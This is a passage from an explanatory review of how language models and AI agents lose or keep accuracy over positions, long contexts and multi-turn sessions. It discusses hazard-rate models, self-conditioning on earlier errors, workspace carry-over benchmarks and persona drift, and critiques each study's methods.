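All of these experiments measure position within a single prompt or reply, but in a long session, requests usually arrive one at a time. Each reply typically has its own token limit, so a hard first task doesn't use up the tokens available for the fifth. The model should also skip requests less often when there is only one new request to answer. The results apply more directly when a user gives an agent a list of ten tasks in one message.

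Long sessions have problems that a single reply doesn't, such as misleading tool results, half-finished files and compaction. They are also far longer than the replies in REST and involve many more items than its prompts, which contain two to twelve questions each.

The slopes therefore can't simply be extended to later positions. At −0.22 logits per position, a model that starts at 51% accuracy would fall to about 0.02% by the fortieth request. By contrast, the agent that Semenov and Dorofeev ran through 89 tasks in one session had no measurable loss of accuracy, although their software kept the agent's active history short.

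The position of the question in the input also differs between experiments and sessions. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed single GSM8K questions at different points in long filler text and tested nine models. With 64,000 tokens of input, a Qwen model scored 94% when the question was at the end and 0% when it was in the middle, and MiMo-V2-Flash fell from 96% to 8%. In a session, the newest request is normally at the end, where these two models did well. This kind of failure is more likely to affect a rule from the first turn than the latest question.

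A fairly small experiment could compare the two settings. An evaluator could give a model the same five AIME problems in one prompt, one per turn in a continuing conversation, and each in a fresh session, rotating the order in the first two conditions. If accuracy fell at later positions in the single prompt but not at later turns, competition between problems within one reply would be the likely cause. If it fell in both, the earlier problems and answers in the context would be a more likely cause, and the effect would be more relevant to long sessions.

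## Experiments that lengthen the context or chain many steps

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without an error (0.99^100) and a 5% chance of finishing 300. Success on whole tasks therefore falls with length even when there is no position effect, that is, when the model is as accurate at step 300 as at step 1.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this arithmetic around to find the longest task a model can manage:

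number of steps = ln(required chance of no errors) ÷ ln(accuracy per step)

If a 50% chance of finishing the task is good enough, 99% accuracy per step allows 69 steps and 99.9% allows 693. The improvement of 0.9 percentage points would hardly show up on a benchmark of short questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. The formula assumes that accuracy is constant and that the model never corrects a mistake.

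### Constant and rising hazard

In the example above, the hazard (the chance that a run still free of errors fails at the next step) is 1% throughout. Suppose a second model has a hazard of 0.5% for the first 50 steps and 1.5% for the next 50. It also finishes 37% of 100-step tasks, but it gets worse along the way. This difference is hidden in the final success rates but visible after 50 steps, when 61% of the first model's runs are still free of errors, compared with 78% of the second's.

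*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* estimates hazards with an equation that closely resembles a position model:

logit(hazard at this step) = term for this step + effects of the experimental conditions

If the hazard is constant, the step terms are all equal. If they grow, failure becomes more likely as the run goes on.

### The half-life of an agent

The evaluation group METR records how long people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and how often AI agents complete them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant hazard of failure per minute of human working time fits the results about as well as METR's own curve. Each agent would then have a half-life, so one that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

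Ord gave up this hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. In a new analysis that fitted a curve with a changeable hazard, the estimated hazard fell over the task for every model. With the typical fitted curve, the agent in the example would complete about 35% of two-hour tasks rather than 25%.

But a falling hazard can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord had pointed out in a footnote to the first paper. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing in each minute of half the tasks and a 10% chance in each minute of the other half. The average hazard starts at 5.5%. After 20 minutes, most runs of the hard tasks have failed, and the average hazard among the remaining runs is 2.2%, although each task's own hazard hasn't changed.

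Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however precisely METR measures the curve. Running each task several times gives more information. If the hazard is constant, an agent should succeed at a two-hour task as often as it succeeds in both of two runs of a comparable one-hour task. If the hazard rises, the second hour is riskier than the first, so the agent should succeed at the two-hour task less often than it succeeds in both one-hour runs.

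Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the first release of the data, runs started at different times gave evidence against a constant or falling hazard for the five strongest models, including o3 and GPT-5. The evidence was weaker in the second release. It pointed the same way for three of the five models with enough runs started at different times, but for none of the ten strongest models when Zhao used all runs and kept only tasks whose length came from timing people.

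Even the stronger result may not reflect change during a task. It could also arise if two-hour tasks are harder per minute than one-hour tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that difficulty for AI models barely changes across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises with length outside that range. A minute of human work is therefore not a uniform unit of difficulty, so finding out whether late steps are harder requires experiments with uniform steps.

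### A long task made of identical steps

In an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the task requires, and the word given in each turn determines what to look up, so the model only has to carry out the steps without planning them.

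The scoring also keeps one early mistake from making every later answer wrong. A turn counts as correct if the total has changed by the right amount since the previous turn, even if the previous total was wrong.

The main experiment used seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a steady 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate. Accuracy on individual turns also kept falling during the session, so a constant error rate compounding over turns can't fully explain the failures.

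The steps are not quite identical, however. The total starts at zero, so the first turn requires no real addition, and by turn 100 the total usually has three digits. But the models stayed nearly perfect over long sessions when they only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two new numbers each turn. Their accuracy fell slowly when they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total. Keeping track of a changing value seems to be harder for them than looking up numbers or adding them alone.

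### Errors that lead to more errors

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. No such experiment tested the claim about "momentum" in long factual answers.

With no errors in the history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length (or larger totals) lowered their accuracy. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect. With errors in the history, accuracy dropped for all of these models, including the largest, and more so as the share of errors rose. The histories were equally long, so length can't explain the difference. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

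Self-conditioning is a form of carry-over, and it would make sessions drift apart, because a run with an early mistake would decline while a run without one held steady. In a position model, this would appear as slopes that differ between sessions. An analysis of hazard would not detect it, because hazard covers only the first failure, and until then the history contains no errors. For the same reason, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B made its *first* errors so soon.

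Reasoning before answering removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. In thinking mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. Reinforcement learning may also explain the result, by training these models to get the right answer more than to produce likely text. Prompting other models to write out their steps did not remove the effect. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so this simple form of the problem may be less common than it was in 2025.

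Sinha and colleagues also found that Gemma3-12B, which answered without reasoning, stayed accurate for longer when they kept only the most recent turns in its context. Smaller windows worked better. Dropping earlier turns removes old errors and old text together, so the gain doesn't show which of them had reduced accuracy. The method works here only because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past, whereas an agent that still needed a decision from turn 3 would lose it once that turn left the window.

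The evidence from realistic agent tasks is much weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. But nobody changed the history in those runs, so the agents may have repeated mistakes simply because the tasks were too hard for them.

### Counting, adding and spotting repeats

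*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored several abilities separately within the same session. Qwen3-8B, running without reasoning, received 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write a running count, copy a code in capitals and add two integers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead.

The count was never wrong across 8,000 steps in 20 sessions. Errors in copying and adding (which Serval calls local processing) occurred in roughly 0.4 to 0.5% of steps. Their rate showed no clear trend, although the data don't rule out that it doubled. Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse, as its hazard rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the session to 1.1% in the second.

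Part of that rise comes from harder items. A code can't reappear after 150 or 300 steps until late in the session, and the model missed these distant repeats more often. It missed 7 of 120 repeats after 5 or 40 steps in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so these closer repeats show no sign of becoming harder. False alarms increased from 1 in 3,860 new codes in the first half to 39 in 3,740 in the second. By then the context contained far more old codes that the model could confuse with a new one, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of length.

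Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before each record. The software dropped each block from the history afterward, so at step 100 the prompt was only 14% longer than without the blocks. Even so, the count went wrong in all 20 sessions, and again in all 20 on a second machine. It rarely recovered after going wrong. The error rate for copying and adding was 0.58% with the blocks and 0.77% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

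Relevant text could cause the same damage. A list of the codes seen so far reduced errors in duplicate recognition but disrupted the count in every session. A memory tool that adds useful notes to each message could therefore improve performance on one kind of item and worsen it on another, and an average over all items might hide the difference.

Further experiments showed how the count depended on the history. When Serval made one earlier count 10 too high, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 sessions. If the correct count also appeared before each new message, the model returned to it within two steps. The same reminder prevented every counting error in 200 steps with irrelevant blocks, whereas 15 of 20 sessions failed without it. With neutral text of the same length in its place, 19 of 20 sessions failed. But the reminder came from software that tracked the correct count,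 and an agent's real work often involves facts that no other program tracks.

### More text around the same question

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* used far more text than Serval's short blocks, up to 64,000 tokens, and three kinds of filler: ordinary prose from Wikipedia and the news, solved math problems, and unanswered math problems. In the main experiment, the target was a grade-school math question. These are the results at the greatest length for the five models tested with all three kinds of filler. Each pair gives accuracy with the question at the end of the input, then in the middle.

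| Model | No filler | Ordinary prose | Solved problems | Unanswered problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 90%, 58% | 94%, 0% | 92%, 4% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 100% | 98%, 100% | 96%, 8% | 98%, 4% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 96% | 86%, 72% | 90%, 56% | 82%, 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 98%, 96% | 98%, 98% | 98%, 76% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92% | 98%, 96% | 98%, 92% | 96%, 60% |

Each percentage comes from 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The large differences show that the content of the surrounding text mattered more than its length. MiMo-V2-Flash answered every question correctly when the questions were placed in the middle of ordinary prose, but almost none when they were placed in the middle of an equal amount of text made up of other math problems.

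Many of the failures look like answers to the wrong question. Across the two kinds of math filler, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to one of the filler problems when the question was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. With unanswered problems, this is partly because the prompt contains many questions that a reader could reasonably take to be the one to answer. Four newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, still lost 18 to 54 points at this length when the question was in the middle of unanswered problems. These models weren't tested with ordinary prose, so their results don't separate the effect of content from the effect of length.

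The condition most like an ordinary session put solved problems first and the new question at the end. In this condition, the five models scored 90 to 98%, compared with 92 to 100% without filler. A long history of correct work on similar problems lowered their accuracy little, if at all, which fits Sinha and colleagues' results for the largest models with error-free histories. However, the models had not written the solutions themselves, and they received them in one prompt instead of over many turns.

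Accuracy can fall even when the question comes last. When the target was a multiple-choice science question, putting 8,000 tokens of unanswered questions before it lowered the accuracy of three models by 28 to 46 points. Serval also cites a 2025 study by Du and colleagues in which longer inputs lowered performance even with no confusing content, when the added text was only blank space or tokens that the model could not attend to.

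### Longer chains on frontier models

Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2025. *ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the leading models of autumn 2026. The models wrote programs that simulate chain-reaction machines in 3D, with parts such as ramps, dominoes and seesaws. In one task, the machines had 4 to 13 stages, and an AI judge scored from 0 to 10 how well each stage worked and set off the next.

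Scores fell as the number of stages rose. Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra answering directly both scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage machines as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, declined the least. The software around the model also made a large difference to its average score on this task, which was 5.3 in Codex and 2.5 when answering directly.

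The average share of working stages would be much lower in longer machines even with a constant hazard. If each stage has an 80% chance of working and a failure stops everything after it, the average share is 59% for a 4-stage machine and 29% for a 13-stage one. The reported fall is steeper than that, but longer machines are also harder to design, because more parts have to fit together in the same space. The stages also belong to one program, so their number measures task size, not position in a session. To isolate position, Peng and colleagues would have to place the same segment early in some machines and late in others, with working stages before it.

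### "Cognitive fatigue" and other mechanisms

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, offer a more general account of why long outputs get worse. They combine three measurements from inside the model into a Fatigue Index, which they calculate after every token:

index = 0.40 × loss of attention to the prompt + 0.35 × abnormal uncertainty + 0.25 × internal drift

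Attention weights describe how much the model draws on each earlier token. Uncertainty here means how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens, and very low or very high values count as abnormal. Internal drift is the distance between the model's current internal state and its state at the end of the prompt.

In 27,405 texts from OPT-2.7B, a small open model, the index correlated with the amount of repetition at 0.82 to 0.86. Part of this correlation is built into the index, as Marwah and colleagues acknowledge, because repetitive text is easy to predict and so lowers the model's uncertainty. Attention to the prompt has the largest weight in the index, but on its own it was worse than chance at identifying the most repetitive texts.

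Marwah and colleagues varied the length of neutral filler, the place of the evidence in the prompt and the numerical precision of the model. More filler reduced attention to the prompt. But attention weights add up to one, so more text tends to leave less for any given part of it, even in a model that is working well. They didn't change the internal measurements directly to see whether errors followed, so the experiments don't show that fatigue, in this sense, *causes* failure. The texts were also at most 120 tokens long, about a paragraph, which is far shorter than an agent session of 100,000 tokens, and the models had no more than 13 billion parameters. The researchers describe "fatigue" as an analogy.

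Self-conditioning has better support, because Sinha and colleagues varied the errors and held the length constant. Its cause inside the model is still uncertain, but they suggest that the model continues the pattern in its context, including any mistakes, much as it learns from solved examples. The altered count in Serval's experiment fits this idea, but the instructions told the model to count from one record to the next, so it may have continued from the wrong number to follow them.

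It is also unclear why inserted text breaks the count. To test whether the text's relevance matters, Serval compared the list of codes already seen with an almost equally long list of codes that never appeared in the task. The count failed in 19 of 20 sessions with either list. The formal comparison was inconclusive but showed no sign that relevance matters. The inserted text may break the count by separating each record from the model's previous answer. Moving the same text to the start of the prompt could test this.

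## Long agent sessions compared with fresh starts

Forty turns into a project, the user of a coding agent can carry on or open a new session. By then the history may contain mistakes and a lot of irrelevant text, but also knowledge of the code and of what the user wants. Comparing continued sessions with fresh ones estimates the combined result, or the total effect of history:

effect of history = logit P(success in the continued session) − logit P(success in a fresh session)

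Suppose that knowing the code adds 0.8 logits, earlier mistakes subtract 0.7 and the length of the history subtracts 0.3. The total is −0.2, so an agent that would succeed 70% of the time in a fresh session succeeds 66% of the time in the continued one. The net change is small because the larger effects mostly offset each other. Without the mistakes, the same history would raise success to 79%.

What counts as a fresh start also varies. An agent's history is in two places, the conversation and the workspace, meaning the files, databases and running programs it has changed. An evaluator can clear either or both. These success rates on a single task are invented:

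| | Workspace kept | Clean workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation kept | 55% | 68% |
| Conversation cleared | 62% | 75% |

Here the whole history lowers performance by 20 percentage points, and the workspace accounts for more of that drop than the conversation does. A user who opens a new session in the same folder would get 62% rather than 75%.

The fresh agent also has to know enough to do the task. A request to undo yesterday's change makes no sense to an agent that has never seen the change. Someone has to rewrite the request to describe the change, and a thorough description will make fresh starts look better than a vague one would.

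### The same subtask inside and outside a project

*HandsOffBench* (2026) has 32 everyday projects, which can take an agent thousands of steps across simulated web applications. Later stages of a project use decisions, numbers and files from earlier ones. The strongest model completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal scaffold and 38.5% with a more developed one. No model completed a whole project, but that alone doesn't show that performance declines as a project goes on. If an agent had a constant 38.5% chance of completing each subtask, independent of the others, it would complete a project of five subtasks less than 1% of the time.

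The benchmark also runs some of the subtasks in isolation, with the same scoring criteria. Agents did substantially worse on these subtasks inside complete projects than in isolation. Since the subtasks are the same, the gap can't come from late subtasks being inherently harder.

The gap between the project and isolated versions of a subtask could still come from their inputs. Inside a project, a subtask may depend on a figure that the agent calculated hundreds of steps earlier. If that figure is wrong and the isolated version supplies the correct one, part of the gap comes from the earlier error. This would be true even if the agent worked just as well at step 2,000 as at step 1.

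*SWE-Residual* (2026) gives an idea of how much the workspace can contribute to the difference between long sessions and fresh starts. Five frontier agents attempted coding tasks both from a clean start and in a workspace left by another agent. On the DeepSWE benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 72.2% to 20.0%, or 2.3 logits. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-6 Sol fell from 71.4% to 36.5%, or 1.5 logits, and that was still the best result from a leftover workspace. The smallest drop for any agent on either benchmark was 20.6 percentage points.

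The leftover workspaces came from three different agents, and all five tested agents did worse with leftovers from each of the three, so one unusually messy predecessor can't explain the result. The ranking of agents on DeepSWE also changed between clean and leftover starts, so a leaderboard based on clean starts could point a user to the wrong agent for taking over unfinished work.

These drops are probably larger than they would be for an agent continuing its own work, because it could use its conversation to help understand the files. They may also depend on how the leftover workspaces were chosen, since a workspace from a failed run is likely to contain more traps than one from a run that was going well. But the smallest drops are close to the 22-point drop in ChainSWE, where each bug fix builds on the results of earlier ones.

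### A hundred changes to one program

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how many requests in a row a coding agent can handle. The agent first writes a small web server that stores and returns records, such as users and orders. It then gets up to 100 requests, each combining five changes, such as renaming a field or adding a new type of record. After every request, a program tests the server, and the session ends at the first turn that the agent fails and can't repair. Seven open-weight models, with 24 billion to 1 trillion parameters, went through the same 20 scenarios in several scaffolds.

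With no feedback and no second attempts, the sessions were short. The best combination of model and scaffold, GLM-5 in Mini-SWE, passed 6.2 turns on average, and most passed fewer than two.

In another condition, the agent saw which checks had failed and got two more attempts at each turn. GLM-5 in the scaffold OpenCode then passed 57.0 turns, up from 4.5. Most of the gain came from the detailed feedback. When the agent got the extra attempts but learned only that some test had failed, it passed 10.7 turns.

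The scaffold also mattered much more in long sessions. Without feedback, GLM-5 did slightly better in Mini-SWE than in OpenCode. With feedback, it passed 15.1 turns in Mini-SWE, about a quarter as many as in OpenCode.

Each session stops at its first unrepaired failure, so the results can be used to estimate the hazard, which is the chance of failing at a given turn if the session has not already failed. If GLM-5's hazard in OpenCode were the same at every turn, an average of 4.5 turns would mean a hazard of about 18% per turn, and an average of 57.0 turns would mean about 1.2%.

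The reported margins of error can be used to check roughly whether the hazard was constant. If it was, the number of turns passed should have a standard deviation slightly larger than its average. GLM-5's results without feedback roughly fit this in OpenCode, but in Mini-SWE the standard deviation was only about half as large as a constant hazard implies. The Mini-SWE failures were bunched more closely around the average, which suggests that the hazard rose during the session. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one of 26 combinations of model and scaffold, with only 20 scenarios.

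The task gets harder as the session goes on, so even a clearly rising hazard would not establish a position effect here. The server starts with two or three types of record and ends with dozens, in up to 6,000 lines of code. A new agent that took over at turn 80 would face the same large program.

Some sessions also ended for reasons largely unrelated to code quality. The OpenHands scaffold raises an error when an agent sends the same message four times in a row. That error made every later request fail, which ended 13 of GLM-5's 20 scenarios. In OpenCode, 8 of Nemotron Super's 20 scenarios ended because the model tried to call tools during compaction. A hazard analysis should count such endings separately so that scaffold faults aren't mistaken for a decline in the model's coding.

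Sobal and colleagues suggest that agents attend less to their instructions as the context grows. A common mistake was to let a field be empty when the instructions prohibited it. Fading attention may explain such mistakes, but the experiment doesn't test for it. It seems unlikely to explain most of the failures without feedback, because those came within the first few turns.

An evaluator could test the idea with a fresh-session control, taking a server that has passed every test up to turn 40 and giving it, with the next request, to a new copy of the agent that has no conversation history. The code and the request would be the same, so any difference in success would come from the conversation. This would be much cheaper than running more full sessions. Sobal and colleagues estimate that one set of 20 scenarios would cost about $13,600 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $22,700 with GPT-5.5, which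 is why they tested only open-weight models.

### Clearing the workspace partway through

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested data analysis agents and reset some of the sessions. Its 68 tasks come from notebooks on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and average 33 requests each. The agent works in a notebook that keeps its variables in memory between requests. A request might change the definition of an active user for the rest of the session, try a different definition once, or return to an earlier version of the analysis.

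The five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged between 32% and 48%. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 points from the first tenth of a task to the last.

Much of that fall probably reflects harder requests. Some requests, such as returning to an earlier version of an analysis, are only possible later in a session, and accuracy was lower on requests that depended on more of the earlier turns. The scoring also adds to the fall, because an agent that uses a wrong intermediate result gets no credit even if it does everything else correctly. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, a correct step still counted after an earlier error. Xu and colleagues attributed 52 to 69% of failures, depending on the model, to the length of the session, and the largest group of these came from reusing wrong intermediate results.

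The agents also took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than early on. Xu and colleagues think that agents come to rely on earlier results and check them less, so earlier errors go uncorrected. That may be true, but an agent that has already loaded and cleaned its data also needs fewer steps.

In the reset experiment, Xu and colleagues cleared the notebook's memory once during each task but kept the conversation. The agent could still read what it had done, but it had to rebuild any variables it needed. They compared accuracy on the remaining turns with accuracy on the same turns without a reset. The reset helped slightly where accuracy without it was below 70%, but did substantial harm where that accuracy was 70% or higher. They attribute this to the reset removing wrong intermediate results from weak sessions and useful ones from strong sessions.

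Chance could produce a similar pattern. Suppose a reset has no effect, and an agent would average 50% on the remaining turns of a task. If it happens to score 25% in the run without a reset, the task goes into the weak group. The run with a reset will probably score closer to 50%, so the reset appears to help. In the strong group, lucky runs without a reset make the reset appear to hurt. This is regression to the mean, and it arises here because the same scores are used both to sort the tasks and to calculate the gain.

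The size of this bias depends on how much scores vary between runs. Across three runs of GPT-5.4, the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.81 points. If the tasks vary independently, that implies a standard deviation of about 7 points for a typical task, and somewhat more if only the turns after a reset are counted. Scores differ much more between tasks, so regression to the mean should shift the groups by only a few points. That might explain the slight gain in weak sessions, but probably not the large loss in strong ones. A second run without a reset would settle this, because one run could be used to sort the tasks and the other as the baseline.

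Even if the pattern is real, it is difficult to use. Xu and colleagues could see from an answer key which sessions were going badly. A user without one would have to check some of the saved results before deciding whether to clear them.

### History from unrelated tasks

*Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (December 2025) tested agents with mostly irrelevant history, unlike the experiments described above, in which the history was relevant to the task. The agents did website tasks in which a later part depended on an earlier one, with records of unrelated tasks inserted between the two. As the history grew from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens, the success rate fell from a baseline of 40–50% to below 10%, a drop of roughly 2 logits.

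The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Llama 4, all released between February and April 2025. Current models may do much better. The agent also had to find the relevant earlier part among unrelated records, so the result doesn't show how well it would do on a new task that didn't depend on anything earlier.

*No Reset* (Froger et al., 2026) compares agents on single tasks and on sequences of tasks. A news article, *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026), reports that Froger and colleagues built sequential versions of GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants, and SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks. In these versions, the conversation, files and effects of earlier actions carry over from task to task. The article reports that agents that did well on single tasks became noticeably less reliable on sequences, but it gives no figures for the decline.

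Froger and colleagues also trained agents on sequences of tasks instead of isolated ones. Voss reports that this made the agents more reliable in continuous sessions, including on kinds of tasks absent from the training. If so, part of the harm from a long history may come from the way developers usually train agents. Training only on isolated tasks does little to teach an agent which parts of an old session to ignore, or how to leave its files in a state that the next task can use.

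### When history helps

A person who has solved ten similar problems usually finds the eleventh easier. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests whether the same is true of agents that do research tasks. Five agents worked through streams of related tasks, both with the state from earlier tasks carried over and with a reset before each task. The gain from history on a task is:

gain = final score with carried-over state − final score after a reset

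The final score comes from a hidden test, so an agent can't improve it just by fitting the results it sees while working. The comparison covers 32 tasks per agent and leaves out the first task in each stream because the agent has nothing to carry over yet.

On average, all five agents reached good solutions sooner when they could draw on earlier work, but their final results were not consistently better. Stopping every run early would therefore tend to show a larger benefit from earlier work than giving the agents time to finish.

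The gains also varied a lot between agents and kinds of tasks. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best after a reset. Claude Sonnet 4.6 benefited substantially from carried-over state and nearly caught up with them. For someone who plans to run a long series of similar tasks, a comparison using only fresh starts would overstate how far Sonnet 4.6 is behind.

In some artificial streams, which the researchers built to control how the tasks were related, several agents had a larger head start in finding good solutions on later tasks. This looks like a helpful position effect, similar to the one in the listening tests, where students did better on many later items.

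But the order of the tasks may matter as much as their number. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, re-examined two methods in which an agent keeps a written memory of what it learned from earlier tasks. They repeated the runs, shuffled the tasks, and found that the agents' improvement depended heavily on the order. Earlier studies had often used a benchmark's default order, which happened to work as a curriculum, and the improvement partly depended on it.

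A gain measured with tasks in one order may therefore not hold for a user whose tasks arrive in a different order. Rotating the order, as PISA does with its booklets, would give a fairer average. But users could not tell from that average what to expect from one particular order, so a study should also report how much the gain varies between orders.

Ye and colleagues also found that results varied between runs even before the agents learned anything, and that learning from experience can amplify this variation. This may be because early lessons, whether useful ones from a lucky success or wrong ones, keep affecting later tasks. In a position model, the slopes would then differ between sessions even for the same agent and the same tasks. A single run per agent is therefore weak evidence of which agent learns better.

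After reading the agents' memories, Ye and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was missing information about the tasks and their environment. An agent that isn't told how a tool behaves has to work it out, and which task comes first may affect how early it does. If much of what agents learn is information the instructions left out, adding it to the instructions would give a fresh agent the same benefit. The measured gain from history would then shrink, even though the experienced agent had not got worse.

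## Whether models keep to instructions, answers and persona over many turns

An agent can get better at its work over a session and still stop following a rule the developer gave at the start. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, made an early attempt to measure this. They prompted two chatbots with a persona each, let them talk to each other, and tested how well they kept to their personas. They found that LLaMA2-chat-70B, a popular open model at the time, drifted significantly within eight rounds.

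In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2026) found that personas still fade, especially when the model also has to do a user's task. The replies increasingly resemble those of the same model without a persona. Models without a persona did better at first, so a fading persona might help with the user's task.

### Persona in long coding sessions

*ContextEcho* examines persona drift in real work. It uses 57 Claude Code and Codex sessions, donated by 29 people, that run from 28 to 2,484 user turns. At chosen points, the software copies the session and asks the model an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language is. The model might say in a fresh chat that it doesn't have preferences, but name Python and explain why after hours of debugging. An AI judge that doesn't see the session rates each reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully in the usual assistant manner).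 There are 25 such probes, but the main results use the five about coding.

The model also gets each probe after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure:

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real history

This is the effect of real content at a given point in the session. It isn't a position effect, because any harm from length alone lowers both scores and cancels out.

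In the comparison between models, 23 models from ten organizations continued one 1,242-turn session from 12 points. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of them. It was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5, about zero for Claude Opus 4.1, and slightly negative for the small model Command R7B. Newer models aren't consistently steadier. In a later extension, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6. But Claude wrote the assistant's side of that session, so for other companies' models the gap measures how much they pick up another model's manner. Nobody has yet tested all 23 on their own transcripts.

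Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 already had a gap at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and the gap then shrank slightly, which doesn't fit a gradual decline. Compaction made almost no difference, with an average change of −0.03 over 169 compactions. The main measurements used only about 30,000 characters of history, so a later position didn't mean a longer input. A rerun with the full history gave the same pattern. A slope fitted to these checkpoints would show a slight improvement but not the shift that came before the first one.

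The exact history doesn't seem to matter much either. Shuffled histories and histories from unrelated sessions caused similar shifts. In experiments by Christina Lu and colleagues, well-defined tasks tended to keep models close to their default behavior and emotional disclosures did not, according to the technology news site The Decoder. These findings could both be true, because *ContextEcho* compares coding with filler, and coding could move a model a little while an emotional conversation moves it much further.

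The size of the drift is uncertain. The main judge's scores gave Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165 on the three-point scale. When judges from five model families scored the replies, they disagreed on whether the average gap was even positive, and their pooled estimate was about 1% of the scale. But all five found more drift in Haiku and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

One test tells the model to output a single command with no introduction or formatting, and a program, not a judge, checks the reply. After the real history, the four Anthropic models in the main comparison broke this rule more often. Most of the other models kept to it, but several wrote far longer replies, at least ten times as long in the worst cases. Newer models often follow such strict formats almost perfectly.

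A reminder of about 78 tokens brought the persona scores of nearly all models close to the maximum. The reminder includes the statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and the probes are questions about its preferences, so the high scores are less impressive than they seem. On four other format rules, the reminder raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points, no more than a placebo with the same structure but no mention of persona.

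### Leveling off or sloping down

Persona drift that appears early and then stays about the same calls for a curve that levels off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, propose one. They measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their predictions separate. One of the two is the model under test, and the other is GPT-4.1, which sees the same conversation and the original goal. Their equation for how the divergence changes is:

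next divergence = current divergence + systematic change + random variation − effect of any reminder

The systematic change depends on the current divergence. If it is upward when divergence is low and downward when divergence is high, there is a level in between where it is zero, and the conversation tends to return there. Dongre and colleagues suggest that a model that has strayed far may be pulled back by the salient parts of its context. They estimate the level by fitting a straight line:

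change from this turn to the next = *a* + *b* × current divergence

level = −*a* ÷ *b*

In one test, a model rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules (three bullet points, a formal academic tone, 100 to 200 words) while the user pushed for a more casual style. For Llama-3.1-70B, *a* was 15.5 and *b* was −1.05, which puts the level at 14.8. Divergence also stayed within a fairly narrow band in a second test, where models played customers of a shop or an airline.

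Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the simulated customers' average divergence by 6 to 12%, and an AI judge's ratings rose by 16 to 27%. In the rewriting task, the fitted level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift.

The fitted lines are weak evidence that anything pulls the model back. If *b* is −1, the next divergence doesn't depend on the current one. Random numbers around a fixed average give the same result, through regression to the mean. In a long random series, the line would also explain half of the variance in the changes, close to the 49% it explained for the 70B model without reminders.

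Each line also seems to be fitted to only seven changes, since eight turns give seven changes and the reported rank correlations are consistent with that number. For the 8B model with reminders, *b* was −2.44. Taken literally, this means each deviation from the level would be followed by one 44% larger on the other side, so the conversation would never settle.

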